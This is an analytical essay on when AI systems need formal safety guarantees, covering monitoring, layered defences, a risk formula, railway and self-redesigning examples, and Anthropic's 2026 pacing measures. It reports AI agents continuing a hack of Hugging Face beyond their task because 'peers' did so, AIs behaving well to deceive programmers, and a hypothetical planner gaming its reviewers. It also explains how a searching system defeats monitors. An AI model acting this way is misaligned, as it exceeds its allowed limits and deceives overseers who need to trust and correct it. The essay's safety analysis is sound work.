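Yudkowsky and Soares expect catastrophe from superintelligent AI, but they don't ask for proof that it is safe. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, if it could carry out a task big enough to stop others from building a worse one. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". They think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works. They also approve of taking justified risks. They expect disaster because nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. That knowledge need not be a theorem. Yudkowsky thought that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in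 the future, people could probably use its simple, robust methods to build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

His pessimism depends on the first critical try and on a guess that about half of the problems with superintelligence would appear only after an AI had begun behaving well in order to deceive its programmers. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on vague theoretical arguments and lengthy parables instead of evidence. The criticism is fair against a claim of near-certainty, but arguments too weak to establish a 95% chance of disaster might still establish a 5% chance, which would be enough to make running the system irresponsible.

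Yampolskiy considers even "Safer AI" insufficient, because "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. Taken literally, this is wrong, because anyone who had to run one of two systems would much prefer one with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction to one with a 1 in 10 chance. The claim is more plausible if it means that any level of safety people could reach would be too low.

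Leake instead wants to use mathematics to give the AI a goal that leaves nothing to interpret. On this view, the goal must be formal, but no one has to prove that the finished system will pursue it.

### Learning from mistakes and adding layers

Other researchers hope to make AI safe the way engineers have made most things safe, by fixing faults and adding safeguards. Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, points out that only about 1 commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident. Deaths per passenger-kilometre fell roughly a hundredfold over 50 years. Barak wants AI systems to comply with their specifications as reliably as each use requires, with more spending on safety where the stakes are higher. He admits that nobody knows how to do this yet. AI developers also don't have 50 years to make similar progress, and they have no single outcome, such as a safe landing,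 to count as a measure of safety.

Barak considers detection more important than prevention. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. Someone who tries 500 times has a more than 99% chance of getting an answer. Suppose instead that a monitor catches only 10% of such requests but reports the sender, and building the weapon takes 50 answers. The chance of getting all 50 unnoticed is about 0.5%. A weak monitor can therefore protect better than a high refusal rate, but only against harm that takes many steps. If one action is enough, the monitor misses it 90% of the time.

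Barak also wants several layers of defence. As with the flight computers, extra layers help most if they fail independently. If 1 in 1,000 harmful actions exploits a weakness common to every layer, the layers will miss at least 1 in 1,000, however many there are. AI monitors could easily share weaknesses with the AI they watch. Großmann quotes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, into a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, but decided to continue, noting "peers doing it".

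In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says the best sceptical reply to such worries is that we can fix problems as they arise. This approach worked for the hole in the ozone layer and for thousands of ordinary inventions. But the reply assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and experts can badly misjudge what is coming. Admiral William Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

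### When a guarantee is necessary

Much of this disagreement is about whether people could measure a system's failure rate, catch its failures and undo them. Suppose a system makes $N$ decisions a year, and each does harm with a probability of at most $f$. Overseers miss a share $m$ of the harmful decisions, and nobody can undo the harm from a share $r$ of those they miss. The chance of irreversible harm in a year is then at most

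$$R = N \times f \times m \times r.$$

People who can show that $R$ is below the risk they are willing to accept can run the system without a proof. The conditions that would stop them from showing this, and so make a guarantee necessary, are:

1. The system could do serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. The acceptable failure rate is lower than tests can show.
3. Tests can't reproduce the conditions in which the system will act.
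4. Nobody has an independent way to notice and correct its errors in time.
5. The system searches well enough to find any gap in its safeguards.

Tests are inadequate if the acceptable failure rate is too low for them to confirm or if they can't reproduce the conditions of use, so only one of those two conditions has to hold. The others must all hold, because each rules out a different alternative to proof. If people can undo the harm, they can learn by trial and error. If an independent overseer catches nearly every error in time, the system can make quite a few. Navaie defends a similar principle, that safety claims should require stricter evidence as the possible failures become more severe and less reversible.

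The condition about searching explains why it is reasonable to fly, even though a crash is irreversible and no feasible test can show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours. Bad weather can trigger a flaw in the software, but it doesn't search for one, so engineers can design carefully and expect the remaining flaws to be triggered rarely. Once something is searching for a flaw, its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. The formula also becomes misleading, because $f$, $m$ and $r$ are no longer separate rates. A system that searches well can choose an action that is harmful, looks harmless and can't be reversed.

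### When a guarantee is possible

People may need a guarantee without being able to get one. To get one, they must be able to state the property they want and model the world well enough that a proof about the model also holds for the real system.

How accurate the model must be depends on the system. As with the dam, if a system finds and exploits every omission from the model, the chance of disaster is as high as the chance of an omission. People who will accept only a 1 in a million risk would then have to be 99.9999% sure that their model leaves out nothing important. The system's ability to exploit what people overlook therefore makes a proof both necessary and hard to trust.

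The best hope for a formal guarantee is to choose a property that depends on very little of the world. Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

### A railway planner and a system that redesigns itself

Two hypothetical systems show how the need for a formal guarantee can vary. One plans track inspections for a railway. Engineers review each plan and can return to the previous one the next morning. The other redesigns itself 1,000 times in a year with nobody monitoring it, and a failure would kill everyone.

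| | Railway planner | Self-redesigning system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a year ($N$) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tests without a failure | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Failure rate those tests allow ($f$) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures that overseers miss ($m$) | 1 in 10 | All |
| Missed failures that nobody can undo ($r$) | 1 in 100 | All |
| Limit on the risk ($R$) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Risk that people will accept | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |

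Suppose human planners cause a serious accident about once in 50 years, and the railway will accept half that risk, or 1 in 100 a year. The AI planner poses at most a tenth of the accepted risk, so the railway can use it without a proof.

The conclusion changes if the planner has learned to postpone inspections in ways the reviewers overlook, perhaps because its developers rewarded cheap plans that reviewers approved. If the same reviewers graded the tests, the 3,000 clean results mean only that they noticed nothing wrong. Suppose the planner postpones one such inspection a week, and each postponement has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an accident. The chance of at least one accident in 50 weeks is then about 40%. Even if the railway puts the chance that the planner has learned to do this at only 5%, the risk is about 1 in 50 a year, twice what the railway will accept.

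The railway now needs either a guarantee or a second team of inspectors who work independently of the reviewers. The guarantee is easy to get here. The rule could require crews to inspect every stretch of track at least once every 30 days, and a short program can check each plan against it. The world model is little more than a list of the track and an accurate record of past inspections. A correct checker will reject any plan that breaks the rule, however clever the planner is.

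For the self-redesigning system, even a 1 in a million risk of killing 8 billion people means an expected 8,000 deaths. The tests can't rule out a risk 100,000 times higher than 1 in a million. For the total risk to be that low, each of the 1,000 redesigns would have to fail less than once in a billion times. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion redesigns without a failure. At an hour each, 10,000 copies working at once would need 34 years. The tests would also leave out most of the versions that matter, because the 500th version doesn't exist until the 499th has designed it.

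All five conditions hold, so a guarantee is needed. But nobody can write down everything that "harmless" should mean for such a system, or be 99.9999% sure of a model of everything it might affect. People therefore shouldn't run the system.

Good supervision alone wouldn't change this conclusion. If overseers caught 99% of the harmful redesigns in time, testers would still need 30 million harmless redesigns. Limiting the possible harm would change it. Nobody needed a proof before DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play Go, for example, because the worst it could do was play badly. It surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day of playing against itself, as Yudkowsky recounts in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*.

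### When a guarantee is necessary but unavailable

People who need a guarantee and can't get one may still be able to change the conditions by limiting what the system can do, slowing it down until overseers can follow, or using a weaker system for the same job. If none of this works, they shouldn't run the system. Yudkowsky and Soares, as well as Aguirre, reach this conclusion about superintelligence as things stand.

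The main objection to waiting for a formal guarantee before running a highly superhuman AI is that somebody else will run one anyway. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) used this argument to defend Anthropic's decision to keep developing AI. Suppose a company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it builds the technology, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

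The arithmetic is right, but it compares only two options. It would be better than either if every company waited until the chance was 95%. Any company that believes it is the most careful can also use the argument, even if it is mistaken. Even if going ahead is the lesser risk, it still carries a 20% chance of disaster.

A guarantee for one system also wouldn't protect anyone from other systems. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be too. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Tegmark and Omohundro try to solve this with hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. That might work, but it would require nearly every maker of powerful chips to cooperate.

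### What developers do in 2026 instead

As of December 2026, no developer has proved a bound on the total harm its leading model could do. Developers rely on tests, monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic has also started to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that people can never reduce the risks to zero but can make them very small. He opposes stopping completely because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

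The essay, published on 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wants the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment and other safety work from teams that advance its models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

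Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of its employees. They could notice errors independently, and such independent checks are still uncommon in the field. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%.

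Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. The law would limit how fast developers can use AI to improve AI, which is the nearest real equivalent to the imaginary system that redesigns itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

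If testers ran 10,000 tasks in those 14 days without a failure, they could rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. That bound would be good enough for the railway planner, as long as the planner wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but far too weak for the self-redesigning system.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude came before the precipice, the waits would add only 84 days in total. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had a different complaint about Anthropic's earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

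Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six weeks might be a natural gap, in which Anthropic would work on models it had already pretrained. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but the embedded evaluators might be able to if their access includes the company's training schedule.
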